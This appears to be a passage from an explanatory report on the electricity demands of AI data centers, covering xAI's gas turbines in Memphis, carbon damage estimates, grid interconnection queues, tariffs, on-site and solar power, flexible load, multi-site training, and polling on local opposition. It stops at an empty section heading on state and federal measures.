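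Gas turbines emit nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs and can aggravate asthma. University of Tennessee researchers analyzed satellite data for TIME magazine and found that peak levels of the gas around the site were 79% higher than before xAI arrived. This is good evidence of added pollution, but it doesn't measure harm to health. Peaks can rise much more than averages, and satellites measure the whole column of air rather than what people breathe at street level. Tests for the city in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but the tests were brief and left out ozone, which forms from nitrogen oxides in sunlight.

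The legal dispute was about whether portable turbines need an air permit. The county health department treated them as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without one. The law center, acting for the civil rights organization NAACP, argued that the federal Clean Air Act contains no such exemption for turbines this large, and in June 2025 it gave notice that it would sue. In July the county issued a permit, valid until 2 January 2027, for 15 turbines totaling 247 MW, on condition that xAI install pollution controls. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rejected the idea that such turbines are exempt from permits because they are portable. The NAACP has since made the same complaint about turbines that power xAI's second data center, located just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

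Colossus 1 had been running for about a year and a half when the EPA made its decision. Six months' use of a 300 MW site is worth $1.5–1.8 billion at ordinary rental prices. A developer with that much to gain from starting early has little reason to wait if regulators enforce a rule only afterward. xAI could evidently afford the pollution controls, since it accepted a permit that required them. Its neighbors were therefore exposed to pollution that the company could have prevented.

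### What the carbon emissions cost

Data centers produce less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. In its 2025 report on AI, the IEA estimated that their electricity use causes about 180 million metric tons of emissions a year. AI-focused data centers use about a third of that electricity, which suggests that they account for roughly 60 million tons. Ostrovsky estimates that the electricity used for AI in the United States produces slightly more carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour than the grid average, because developers have turned to gas.

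The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the worldwide damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide, including heat deaths, lost crops and flooding. The EPA's main estimate, from 2023, is $190 a ton, with future damage discounted at 2% a year. A discount rate of 1.5% raises it to $340. An earlier federal figure, at a rate of 3%, was $51. The Trump administration has largely stopped using such estimates.

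The calculation also needs the emissions per megawatt-hour:

- Burning gas releases 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units. A simple turbine needs about 10 million of these units for each megawatt-hour, so it emits 0.53 tons.
- A more efficient plant, with a second turbine driven by waste heat, emits about 0.35 tons.
- The average for the US grid is about 0.37 tons.

The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run worked out earlier used 513,000 MWh and cost about $800 million. On average US grid power, it would emit 190,000 tons of CO₂ and cause $36 million of climate damage at $190 a ton. A 1 GW site that used 7.1 million MWh a year from simple-cycle gas turbines would emit 3.8 million tons and cause $715 million of damage each year.

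| Project | Emissions (million tons) | Damage at $51 a ton | At $190 | At $340 | Project's own cost | Damage at $190 as share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run, average US grid | 0.19 | $10 million | $36 million | $65 million | $800 million | 4.5% |
| Training run, simple gas turbines | 0.27 | $14 million | $52 million | $92 million | $800 million | 6.5% |
| 1 GW site for a year, efficient gas plant | 2.5 | $128 million | $476 million | $852 million | $9.6 billion | 5.0% |
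| 1 GW site for a year, simple gas turbines | 3.8 | $192 million | $715 million | $1.3 billion | $9.6 billion | 7.4% |

These figures are probably somewhat low. They exclude emissions from making the chips and constructing the buildings, and they use the EPA's $190, which is for emissions in 2020 and is in 2020 dollars. They also exclude gas that leaks before it reaches the turbine. If 2% leaks, and methane warms the planet 30 times as much as carbon dioxide by weight over a century, the climate effect rises by about a fifth. For the run on grid power, the grid's average emissions rate may also be too low, because the plants that increase their output for a new customer often burn gas or coal.

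At $190 a ton of carbon dioxide, a simple gas turbine does about $100 of damage per megawatt-hour, more than the $83 assumed for the electricity itself. No aluminum smelter or bitcoin miner could pay that, but OpenAI earns about 15 times as much, so a carbon charge would be unlikely to stop it from building. The charge would influence how developers generate power, since an efficient gas plant would save a 1 GW site about $240 million a year in carbon payments, in addition to saving fuel. But it would not persuade a developer to wait six months for cleaner power, because the delay would cost around $5 billion.

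Total emissions could still become large. Ostrovsky expects US AI data centers to need 100 GW by the end of the decade if current trends continue. If they ran at 71% of capacity and the grid emitted as much per unit of electricity as it does today, they would emit about 230 million tons a year, roughly 5% of current US emissions from energy.

### Savings elsewhere and the rebound effect

AI may also reduce emissions elsewhere in the economy, for example by making factories, buildings and power grids more efficient. The IEA's 2025 report estimated that wide use of existing AI applications could cut energy emissions by about 1.4 billion tons in 2035, more than four times the roughly 300 million tons that data centers would emit that year in its main scenario.

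In *Understanding AI Energy Use*, Koomey and Masanet call this estimate a thought experiment. AI could also make oil and gas cheaper to extract, or draw passengers from public transit into self-driving cars. Koomey and Masanet consider it impossible to know in advance whether AI will increase or decrease energy use in the long run.

Rebound can also reduce the savings. Suppose AI cuts the fuel a truck needs per kilometer by 10%, and cheaper deliveries lead companies to drive 4% farther. Fuel use then falls by 6.4% (0.90 × 1.04 = 0.936), so more than a third of the saving is lost. If they drove over 11% farther, fuel use would rise. In the IEA's scenario, rebound would have to cancel nearly four fifths of the savings before data centers' own emissions outweighed the rest. That much rebound is uncommon for a single use of energy, but it is harder to rule out if AI speeds up growth in the whole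 economy.

More importantly, the savings may have little to do with frontier training. Ostrovsky notes that many of them would come from traditional machine learning, which differs from large language models and usually needs far less computing. A company can't count savings that existing software could deliver as a benefit of its next training run. Adoption is also slow. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that a lack of digital skills and data is holding energy companies back. Frontier models might still help the climate by speeding up research on batteries or reactors, but no one can yet reliably estimate that benefit.

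A Berkeley Lab report, quoted in E&E News' *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, finds that computing in data centers is still growing faster than its efficiency. Koomey and Masanet doubt that this is a true rebound, in which more efficient chips increase demand. They think demand is growing because the technology is new and spreading quickly. If they are right, more efficient chips keep emissions lower than they would otherwise be.

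### Making developers pay

State regulators have the most direct remedy, which is a special tariff for large users. In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission approved one for AEP Ohio, the utility whose queue was full of speculative requests. New data centers above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW.

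Such a tariff mainly protects against the worst case in the invented example, in which the utility spends an extra $1 billion a year on a site that never opens. If the developer still owed 85% of that sum, other customers would pay about $108 per megawatt-hour toward fixed costs instead of $150. The utility can enforce the tariff by demanding collateral and suing for unpaid bills. The protection still depends on the developer's credit and the length of the contract, which may end before power plants and lines built to last decades wear out.

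A state tariff can't undo the effect of PJM's auctions, because a data center that pays its own bill in full can still raise the price of capacity for everyone else. PJM's market monitor therefore wants PJM to require data centers to buy capacity in a separate auction or bring their own new power plants. The credit rating agency Moody's has noted that other US power markets already require new large users to sign supply contracts that cover the cost of new generation.

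PJM's backstop purchase was supposed to do something similar, with contracts of up to 15 years that large users would pay for. But PJM can't bill those users itself, and when it filed the plan, it said success depended on states protecting their own customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). As of August, no state had adopted the necessary rules. FERC suspended the plan until 28 February 2027 over who would pay, and PJM has since filed a revised version.

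On 16 November, PJM made another proposal that would study new power plants, lines and large users together to identify the grid upgrades each data center requires. States and utilities could then bill the companies directly, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*. FERC has not yet approved the plan, and a data center trade group warns that it could cause longer delays.

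Ohio and New Hampshire let data centers buy power from private suppliers outside the regular grid. Reason argues that this protects other customers better than a moratorium would. It does keep the cost of new lines and plants off their bills, but if the private supplier burns gas, neighbors still breathe the exhaust, so the approach works only alongside strict air permits.

Companies have also promised to cover costs their data centers create. In January 2026 Microsoft said it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centers. In February Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its sites need and to offset the price increases its demand causes for other customers. The promise to offset price increases goes further than most tariffs, because it covers the indirect effect of Anthropic's demand on prices in markets like PJM's. On 4 March,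 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They agreed to build, bring or buy new generation for their data centers, and to pay for it and for grid upgrades even if they don't use the power.

The White House pledge has no penalties, and the federal government doesn't set household electricity rates. Customers whose bills rise can't sue a company for breaking the pledge. Its promises become enforceable only when a company puts them in a contract with a utility, or when a state commission writes them into a tariff. They also cover only electricity bills, not damage to the climate. Some states charge power plants for carbon emissions, at prices far below $190 a ton, but in most of the country a developer that burns gas pays nothing for the damage its emissions cause.

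## How data centers get power when the grid is slow

Even a developer that offers to pay for every line and substation it needs has to wait for engineers to study the connection and crews to build it. For US power plants that opened in 2025, the median time from request to operation was more than five years, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up*. Few AI companies will accept such a wait when a six-month delay can cost them about $5 billion per gigawatt. Instead, they can generate their own power, agree to use less when the grid is short, or divide one training run among several smaller sites.

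### The steps of a connection

Interconnection follows roughly the same steps for a power plant and a data center, although the two join separate queues. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* describes the US process:

1. **Request.** The developer applies to the grid operator or utility, usually with a deposit and proof that it controls the land.
2. **Impact study.** Engineers add the project to a computer model of the grid and simulate the hours of highest demand. If the project would overload a line or transformer, they estimate what an upgrade would cost. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this stage.
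3. **Facilities study.** If the developer goes ahead, engineers work out the physical connection and give it a second quote.
4. **Agreement.** The developer signs a contract that covers its share of the costs.
5. **Construction.** The utility builds the upgrades, and only then can the project use the grid in full.

The median time from request to agreement was 34 months for agreements signed in 2023. Repeated studies take up much of that time. In one recent group of projects, PJM ran three rounds of impact studies, averaging 120, 183 and 152 days, according to PJM's *Interconnection Study Statistics* (2026). The number of projects fell from 306 in the first round to 130 in the third. The projects that withdrew had spent an average of 536 days in the process.

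These records are for power plants. Statistics on data centers are patchier, but PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) reports that PJM needs two years to study either a power plant or a data center, before any construction.

### Why queues fill with speculative projects

Developers withdraw most of their requests to connect power plants to the grid. Of the generating capacity that entered US queues between 2000 and 2020, developers had withdrawn 75% by the end of 2025, and only 13% was running. In 2025 alone they withdrew more than 750 GW, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of the Berkeley data.

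The main reason is that filing a request costs little, and a developer doesn't learn the price of a connection until the operator has studied the request. Suppose each site has a one in four chance of an affordable connection. A developer that files one request finds a usable site 25% of the time, while one that files five finds at least one 76% of the time. If it needs only one site, it then drops at least four of the five requests. Every developer has the same incentive, so the queue grows, the studies slow down, and extra requests become more attractive.

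Withdrawals also upset other developers' plans. In each study, engineers assume that projects further ahead in the queue will pay for certain upgrades, and if one drops out, they may have to redo the studies for the projects behind it. One restudy raised the upgrade bill for a 242 MW wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had opened.

Grid operators have responded with larger deposits, stricter proof that developers have land, and studies that cover a group of projects and share the costs among them. These rules have helped shrink the queues. Wilson (2026), in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, counts more than 1,800 GW of withdrawals among projects that joined since 2020. Works in Progress proposes that operators also auction places in a fast lane. Bidding would discourage projects that are unlikely to be built, since developers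 know better than officials whether their sites face local opposition or have protected birds. But if data centers and factories bid in the same auction, AI companies would probably win most of the places, including some that would do more good if they went to other bidders.

The queue for large users in Texas shows how misleading the raw totals are. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, had requests to connect 143.5 GW of data centers in October 2025. By August 2026 its queue of large users, most of them data centers, had reached 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record demand. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that when ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it left 302 GW out of its first group study. It provisionally put 66 GW in the top tier, for projects with the firmest commitments, and 128 GW in a second tier that would share whatever capacity the study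 finds. Even the top tier would raise the state's peak demand by almost three quarters if developers built all of it.

### Too few plants, connections or machines

Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers and lacks only the connections to deliver it. That is true for most of the year, but not during the busiest hours in some regions. In 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity sat unused half the time. But PJM fell 6.8 GW short in its last capacity auction, and ERCOT has forecast that it won't have enough power to meet demand in summer 2028. Connecting data centers faster would make those shortages worse unless the data centers cut their use during peak hours or brought their own supply.

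The two shortages are linked, because a finished power plant adds nothing to the grid's supply until it is connected. According to Works in Progress, a PJM capacity auction that cost $14.7 billion would have cost 63% less if 30% of the renewable projects stuck in the queue for five years or more had connected. That estimate probably overstates how much faster studies would save, since developers would have abandoned many of those projects anyway. Projects with 549 GW of capacity already have at least a draft connection agreement and still aren't running, so something other than the studies is holding them up, such as financing, permits, construction or equipment.

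The newsletter Hyperdimensional describes transmission lines, transformers and gas turbines as in very short supply, and says the shortages are unlikely to be fully resolved in the next few years. In 2025 buyers typically waited two to three years for a large transformer, which changes the voltage between the grid and a site. Some buyers of the largest gas turbines faced waits of five years or more, so a developer that builds its own gas plant to avoid waiting for a grid connection may still face a long delay. Demand has kept rising since, and the gas capacity in US connection queues grew by 86% in 2025, to 253 GW.

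### New rules in 2026

In 2026, federal regulators pressed grid operators to connect large electricity users faster. On 18 June, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered the six regional operators under its jurisdiction to justify or change their rules on studies, cost sharing, on-site generation, flexible users, and power plants built near large users.

Results have been slow. On 9 October, FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to cut power to large users that don't bring matching new generation. FERC objected that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

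In November, PJM proposed a replacement that would study power plants and large users together, halving the length of the study stage. It would also let a data center connect before the utility finishes its upgrades if the site can cut its power use within five minutes of an order. The first failure to do so would bring a 120-day suspension and the second would end the service, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). Even if FERC approves the plan, PJM doesn't expect to open the first round of faster studies until late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). Developers in that round would get their results in late 2028 and then have to wait for construction.

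Other operators have proposed different terms. ISO New England would require large users that want guaranteed service to bring new power supply. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which covers much of the Great Plains, would cap other customers' contribution to a large user's grid upgrades at $25 million per connection point, or less for smaller sites, and the developer would pay the rest. This would protect other customers without deterring many AI companies, since even $500 million of upgrades would add only about 1% to the cost of a $44 billion site.

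Some states, including Ohio, have also introduced special tariffs for large users. *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey v 3.0* (2026), a review by the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission, concludes that such tariffs are the strongest protection available against the cost of failed projects.

Texas law requires anyone who wants to connect more than 75 MW to prove control of the land, pay at least $100,000 for a study and disclose similar requests, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that in September the state's utility commission adopted rules without the non-refundable fee it had proposed in March, and gave projects more time to start drawing power.

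The commission approved ERCOT's group study in June, but on 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking connections. ERCOT then paused the study and stopped letting new data centers of 75 MW or more start drawing power. As of late November, there was no public sign that it had lifted the pause. ERCOT's audit findings are due on 10 December.

### On-site gas

Gas generators are the quickest substitute for a grid connection. xAI used them to open a data center in Memphis within 122 days. Works in Progress reports that 62% of data centers are considering off-grid power, to start sooner or improve reliability. Off-grid projects have also grown. When Epoch AI published *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, it knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation, but the Texas campus with 2.3 GW of gas engines exceeds that.

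On-site gas power costs slightly more than grid power. Generators for a 1 GW site cost about $3 billion, or $0.39 billion a year at the recovery factor used for the building. Fuel for simple turbines adds $0.28 billion a year if gas is $4 per million British thermal units. Together, these costs average about $95 per MWh over 7.1 million MWh a year, before maintenance, compared with the $83 assumed for the grid.

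A 1 GW site with simple turbines burns about as much gas in a year as a million American homes, so developers have to build near a large pipeline. They also need air permits, which Texas stopped issuing to data centers for almost two months in the autumn of 2026. Developers who want to avoid the longest waits for equipment have to buy many small engines or turbines instead of a few large, efficient ones.

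Most developers still want a grid connection eventually, because grid power is more reliable and usually cheaper. Once connected, a company with 1 GW of demand and 1 GW of its own generators might hope to pay for no grid service. But if its generators fail, the grid could suddenly have to supply the full 1 GW. PJM therefore wants to let a customer subtract at most 50 MW of on-site generation from the demand it pays for, with some exemptions.

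FERC has also told PJM to offer services for sites that limit what they draw from the grid. A data center that runs mostly on its own power could avoid some expensive upgrades, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026) explains that in Texas, a site with no grid connection generally falls outside ERCOT's process.

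### Solar with batteries

Solar panels and batteries need no pipeline, and developers can build them quickly. Peak solar output on the ERCOT grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025. Battery capacity went from almost nothing to 8.6 GW over about the same period.

A rough calculation shows what a 1 GW AI site would need. At the utilization assumed before, it uses 19.4 GWh a day.

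1. Panels in a sunny region produce the equivalent of about six hours of full output a day. The site needs 3.2 GW of them, or about 3.5 GW to make up for losses in the batteries.
2. Running for 16 hours without useful sunlight takes 13 GWh of batteries.
3. If panels cost $1 million per megawatt and batteries $200,000 per megawatt-hour, the total is $6.1 billion, or about $0.8 billion a year.
4. If gas generators supply the remaining fifth of the energy during winter and cloudy weeks, the site saves about $0.23 billion a year in fuel.

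Adding solar to a site that already has gas generators would raise its costs by nearly $0.6 billion a year, or 6%. At $190 per ton of carbon dioxide, simple turbines would cause $715 million in climate damage a year. Solar would avoid about four fifths of that damage, a benefit roughly equal to the extra cost. The benefit would exceed the cost if batteries were cheaper, but fall short of it at a cloudier site.

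Land limits such a site more than money does. The panels would cover around 80 square kilometers, an area larger than Manhattan, which rules out most places near cities. The site would also need backup power for long cloudy spells, so its developer couldn't avoid the generator shortage entirely.

### Flexible load

Utilities and grid operators size the grid for its few busiest hours. A data center that cuts its draw in those hours can use spare capacity the rest of the year, without new power plants. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the United States could add 76 GW of demand this way if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity, and 98 GW if they gave up 0.5%.

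The researchers used hourly demand records from 2016 to 2024 for 22 regions, which together account for about 95% of US peak demand. They took each region's past summer and winter peaks as the most its system could serve. Then they added a constant new load to every hour and measured how much of it would go over the limit:

curtailment rate = energy cut / (new load × 8,760 hours)

They increased the new load until the rate reached 0.25% or 0.5%, and added up the results for all the regions.

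In a hypothetical region with a past peak of 100 GW, a new load of 5 GW pushes total demand above that peak only when other demand exceeds 95 GW. If that happens for 50 hours a year, by 2 GW on average, the new load has to give up 100 GWh of the 43,800 GWh it could use in a year, or 0.23%.

A rate of 0.25% equals 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, though the cuts would usually be partial and spread over more hours, about 85 a year in the Duke estimate. At rental prices of $10–12 billion per gigawatt a year, the lost computing would be worth $25–30 million. Hyperdimensional argues that utilities should offer data centers faster connections in return for flexibility, because discounts on power are too small to interest developers. The numbers support this, since a developer could accept 22 hours of cuts every year for decades and lose less than it would from one six-month delay.

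The 76 GW is closer to a ceiling than a forecast. Norris and colleagues didn't model the limits of individual power lines, so a data center's local line might be full even when the region has power to spare. They also left out plant breakdowns and startup times, and they used past demand, so new factories and electric cars would take up some of the same capacity. Hyperdimensional puts AI's expected need at 50–75 GW over five years, which would just fit. Ostrovsky's projection of 100 GW for US AI data centers by the end of the decade would exceed the available capacity even at the higher curtailment rate.

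Data centers can draw less power from the grid by slowing their chips, moving work to another region, switching to batteries or generators, or saving the state of a training run and pausing it. A paused run still uses power, because idle chips use 25–35% of their peak power, according to *PowerScale* (Mehboob and Zink, 2026). If data centers cut back on the hottest afternoons, users of AI services might notice slower answers.

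Real contracts may require much more than 22 hours of cutbacks. Under the Texas group study, ERCOT would guarantee each second-tier site a certain amount of power. To use more, a site would have to cut back when ERCOT ordered it to or add its own generation, according to Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026). ERCOT wouldn't promise how often the extra power would be available.

SPP has proposed a service that cuts customers' power to zero whenever the local price exceeds $25 per MWh. This might suit a bitcoin miner with old machines, who can't pay more than $35 per MWh. An AI company that earns $1,500 per MWh would give up valuable work to avoid a trivial expense.

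Grid operators also need to know when data centers will cut their grid use. If many switch to backup power at once, the sudden drop in demand can destabilize the grid. PJM has proposed rules that would require data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances.

### Sites abroad and in orbit

A developer can also build in a country whose grid has more spare capacity. Epoch AI notes that China, India and the European Union have built high-capacity direct-current lines, some carrying more than 10 GW, while the largest US lines carry only 6–7 GW over long distances. OpenAI and its partners announced a 1 GW site in Abu Dhabi in 2025. But the US government controls exports of advanced chips, and a developer may hesitate to keep its most valuable model weights under a foreign government's jurisdiction.

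Google is exploring solar-powered data centers in space. In the right orbit the sun shines almost constantly, and there is no wait for a grid connection. But rockets have to carry everything up, repairs are difficult, and heat can leave only as radiation. Each square meter of a flat radiator at 60 °C gives off about 1.4 kilowatts from its two sides, so 1 GW of computing would need at least 0.7 square kilometers of radiators. Orbital data centers seem unlikely to supply gigawatts of computing before 2030.

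### Training across several sites

If no single place can supply enough power, a developer can divide a training run among several sites. The simplest method is data parallelism, in which every site keeps a full copy of the model. At each training step, each site processes part of a batch of data and computes a gradient, which is a list of the adjustments that would most reduce the model's errors. The sites then combine their gradients and make the same update to every copy. They don't have to exchange training data during the run, but they exchange gradients at every step, and a gradient contains one number for every weight in the model.

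Epoch AI examined whether a 10 GW training run could be split among many sites. Its design places data centers beside 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and links them with 4,800 km of optical fiber. Together they would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4. The hypothetical model would have 72 trillion weights and be trained on 2,000 trillion tokens.

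1. Epoch AI estimates that batches of up to 1.1 billion tokens are useful, and that larger ones bring sharply diminishing returns. At that size the run takes 1.8 million steps, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each.
2. At 16 bits per weight, a gradient takes up 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits. A link that carries 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second can send it in 0.19 seconds.
3. Light needs 5 microseconds to travel each kilometer of fiber, so covering the length of the network adds 0.024 seconds.
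4. The exchange therefore takes about 0.22 seconds, less than 5% of the step. Even if every chip sat idle during it, the run would take at most five days longer.

Each link would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. But Epoch AI estimates the whole network would cost about $410 million, or about 0.5% of the $90 billion cost of the data center buildings.

The result depends heavily on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller runs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used batches of at most 63 million tokens for its V3 model. If the largest useful batch were a tenth of Epoch AI's figure, each step would last only half a second, and the same exchange could slow training by up to 45%. A developer would then need faster links or have to overlap the exchange with computation. However, much of the compute for recent models goes to generating synthetic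 data and practice answers, which is easier to divide among distant sites.

The power supply is a weaker part of the design than the network. The largest plant on Epoch AI's list, in Maryland, produces 2% of its potential output because it runs only when local demand peaks. A data center that relied on it would have to cut back at those times, and the other sites would have to take over its share of the batch or wait for it. The plants' spare capacity is also largely the same capacity that the Duke researchers counted, so adding the 10 GW to their 76 GW would count much of it twice. Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that these particular plants could supply that much power.

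Splitting a training run across sites also creates more points of failure and requires permits in many places. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single sites while they can find the power, and to spread out mainly for runs above 10 GW. Utilities may welcome smaller sites because it would be easier to find another customer if an AI company failed.

Waiting for distant sites wastes energy as well as time. Mehboob and Zink simulated training across 100 sites, comparing a setup where every site sent its updates directly to a central hub with one where nearby sites combined their updates first and sent them on less often. The second setup used up to 3.9 times less energy and took no longer. They simulated ordinary long-distance networks, so the saving would probably be smaller on dedicated fiber like Epoch AI's.

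There is little public evidence of how widely developers have spread training across sites. Epoch AI reports that Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 km apart. In 2026 Mehboob and Zink wrote that Microsoft connects data centers in different states to train single models, and that Google spreads its largest runs over several metropolitan areas. They mention both as background and give no figures for power or computation. Training across a few sites is evidently practical, but a frontier run across dozens of sites has only been proposed.

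## Public opposition and legal limits on data center power

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that AI companies would lose the "social permission" to use scarce energy unless their products improved health, education, public services and business (quoted in full in TechRadar's *Microsoft CEO urges AI developers 'to get to a point'*, 2026). Even if a model is worth more than it costs, people who see no benefit to themselves can keep a developer from getting land, permits or a grid connection, and offering to pay more for power may not change their minds.

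By November, about three quarters of American voters opposed a new data center in their community, and nine states had a governor or governor-elect who had imposed or promised a pause on construction. Frontier developers have so far kept building, partly because most of these pauses exempt sites already under construction.

### How opposition becomes a limit

A data center needs approval from several public bodies, and voters choose most of the officials who run them, directly or indirectly:

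- Cities and counties decide whether a data center may occupy the land.
- State environmental agencies issue air permits for gas turbines and stormwater permits for construction.
- Utility commissions set the rates and terms for large users of the grid.
- Legislatures grant or remove tax breaks, and can halt approvals altogether.

Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, points out that offices under the governor's control often issue the air permits that on-site gas plants need. A governor can therefore hold up the gas plant as well as the data center, blocking the quickest alternative to waiting for a grid connection.

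### What Americans told pollsters

Heatmap Pro, a research service run by the climate news site Heatmap, has asked the same polling question four times in a year. In August 2025, 43% of respondents supported a new data center near their home and 42% opposed it. Opposition rose to 51% by February 2026 and to about 75% in August 2026, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The August 2026 poll reached 2,045 registered voters by text message and has a margin of error of 2.3 percentage points. A separate survey, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), found that opposition rose 12 points in four months, so the shift is unlikely to be the result of one pollster's method.

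Other polls differ in wording. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked more than 3,200 adults about "a new data center in your local area" to support AI, and 65% opposed it. A Politico poll described in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* specified a distance of three miles. The Washington Times (2026) reports Gallup's first poll on the subject, TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports a Decision Desk poll, and the Associated Press' *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026) reports a survey of voters in the November election.

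| Poll in 2026 | Location in the question | Opposed | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May | near the respondent | about 70% | 48% |
| Annenberg, June–July | near the respondent's home | 61% | – |
| Politico, July | within three miles of home | 53% of Harris voters, 33% of Trump voters | – |
| Heatmap Pro, August | near where the respondent lives | about 75% | over 60% |
| Decision Desk | near the respondent's home | 69% | 45% |
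| AP Voter Poll, November | in the respondent's community | about 75% | – |

Politico found much less opposition than the other pollsters, even though it asked about a distance of only three miles. Pollsters who offer a neutral answer usually find less opposition, which may explain part of the gap. Politico's poll also shows a difference between the parties, but the AP found majorities opposed in both Republican and Democratic states.

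*Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports that only 8% of people who oppose data centers live near one. Most of the rest presumably formed their views from news coverage or from what they expect a data center to do to their town, so better conduct at existing sites may take a long time to change their minds. Opposition on this scale seems specific to the United States, according to *The opposition to data centers* (Public First, 2026), a slide deck that draws on polling in several countries.

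### Why cheaper or cleaner power may not be enough

Data centers raise household electricity bills in some regions but not in others, and several companies have promised to cover any increase. But bills may not be the neighbors' main concern. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard University's Salata Institute, found that support depended most on whether people thought a data center would make their community a better place to live.

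The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills in a randomized survey experiment, and concluded that people weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities but treated a data center as a question about the AI industry as a whole. That could explain why so many people are opposed, but not why opposition grew so quickly. In the Annenberg survey, the share of respondents who expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years was 39%, unchanged since the spring, while opposition to local data centers jumped.

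Between July 2025 and July 2026, the estimated value of chatbots to American users rose by more than half, while opposition to data centers rose from 42% to 75% in Heatmap's polls. Useful AI can lose public consent, even if Nadella is right that the public would not tolerate useless AI. Its benefits are spread among users everywhere, while the noise, construction and water use of data centers affect the people nearby.

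Water was a major concern in Texas, where Clayton Tucker won election as agriculture commissioner after promising to fight data centers. He told the AP that ranchers everywhere feared for their dwindling supplies. Companies reply that the fear is exaggerated. Altman says 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one almond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). The same article describes a data center project that took 29 million gallons in 15 months before low water pressure led neighbors to notice. That is about what 200 American households use, which is small for a city but noticeable for a local water system, and the secrecy probably damaged trust as much as the water use did.

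Job estimates are also in dispute. Oracle representatives have said that the campus the company is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, will provide 1,000 long-term jobs, but The Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run it at about 100 (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). The city still stands to collect about $30 million a year after a tax reduction.

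Clean power might still win over some opponents. America Is All In's *POLL RESULTS* found people receptive to data centers that run on wind and solar power. The group campaigns for climate action, so the poll needs confirmation from a more neutral source, but its finding fits the view that opinions on data centers are still unsettled.

### Counting halted projects

Most news reports on blocked projects rely on Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) summarizes a narrower count published by the real estate data company Relae. The first-quarter figures below come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026).

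| Quarter of 2026 | Counted by | What it includes | Projects | Announced investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Data Center Watch | blocked or delayed | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
| Second | Data Center Watch | blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Third | Relae | canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

Relae's count of canceled projects rose from seven in the third quarter of 2025 to 16 a year later. Of those 16, local governments formally denied seven and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. The numbers in the table do not show that opposition is fading, because cancellation is a stricter measure than delay.

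Data Center Watch's free summary combines blocked and delayed projects in one total and gives no minimum length for a delay. A project delayed by two months may therefore add as much to the total as one that a council has permanently rejected. Both organizations also rely on announced investment, and some of the projects might have failed anyway for lack of power or customers.

Site costs give a rough way to convert both organizations' dollar figures to gigawatts. A site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power with the computing hardware, or $14 billion without it. Announcements may use either basis, so Relae's $64 billion represents roughly 1.5 to 4.6 GW, and the $198 billion that Data Center Watch counted in the first half of the year represents roughly 4.5 to 14 GW. Even 4.5 GW is close to the 5–6 GW forecast for OpenAI or Anthropic at the end of 2026, but many of the delayed projects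 may still go ahead.

### State and federal measures

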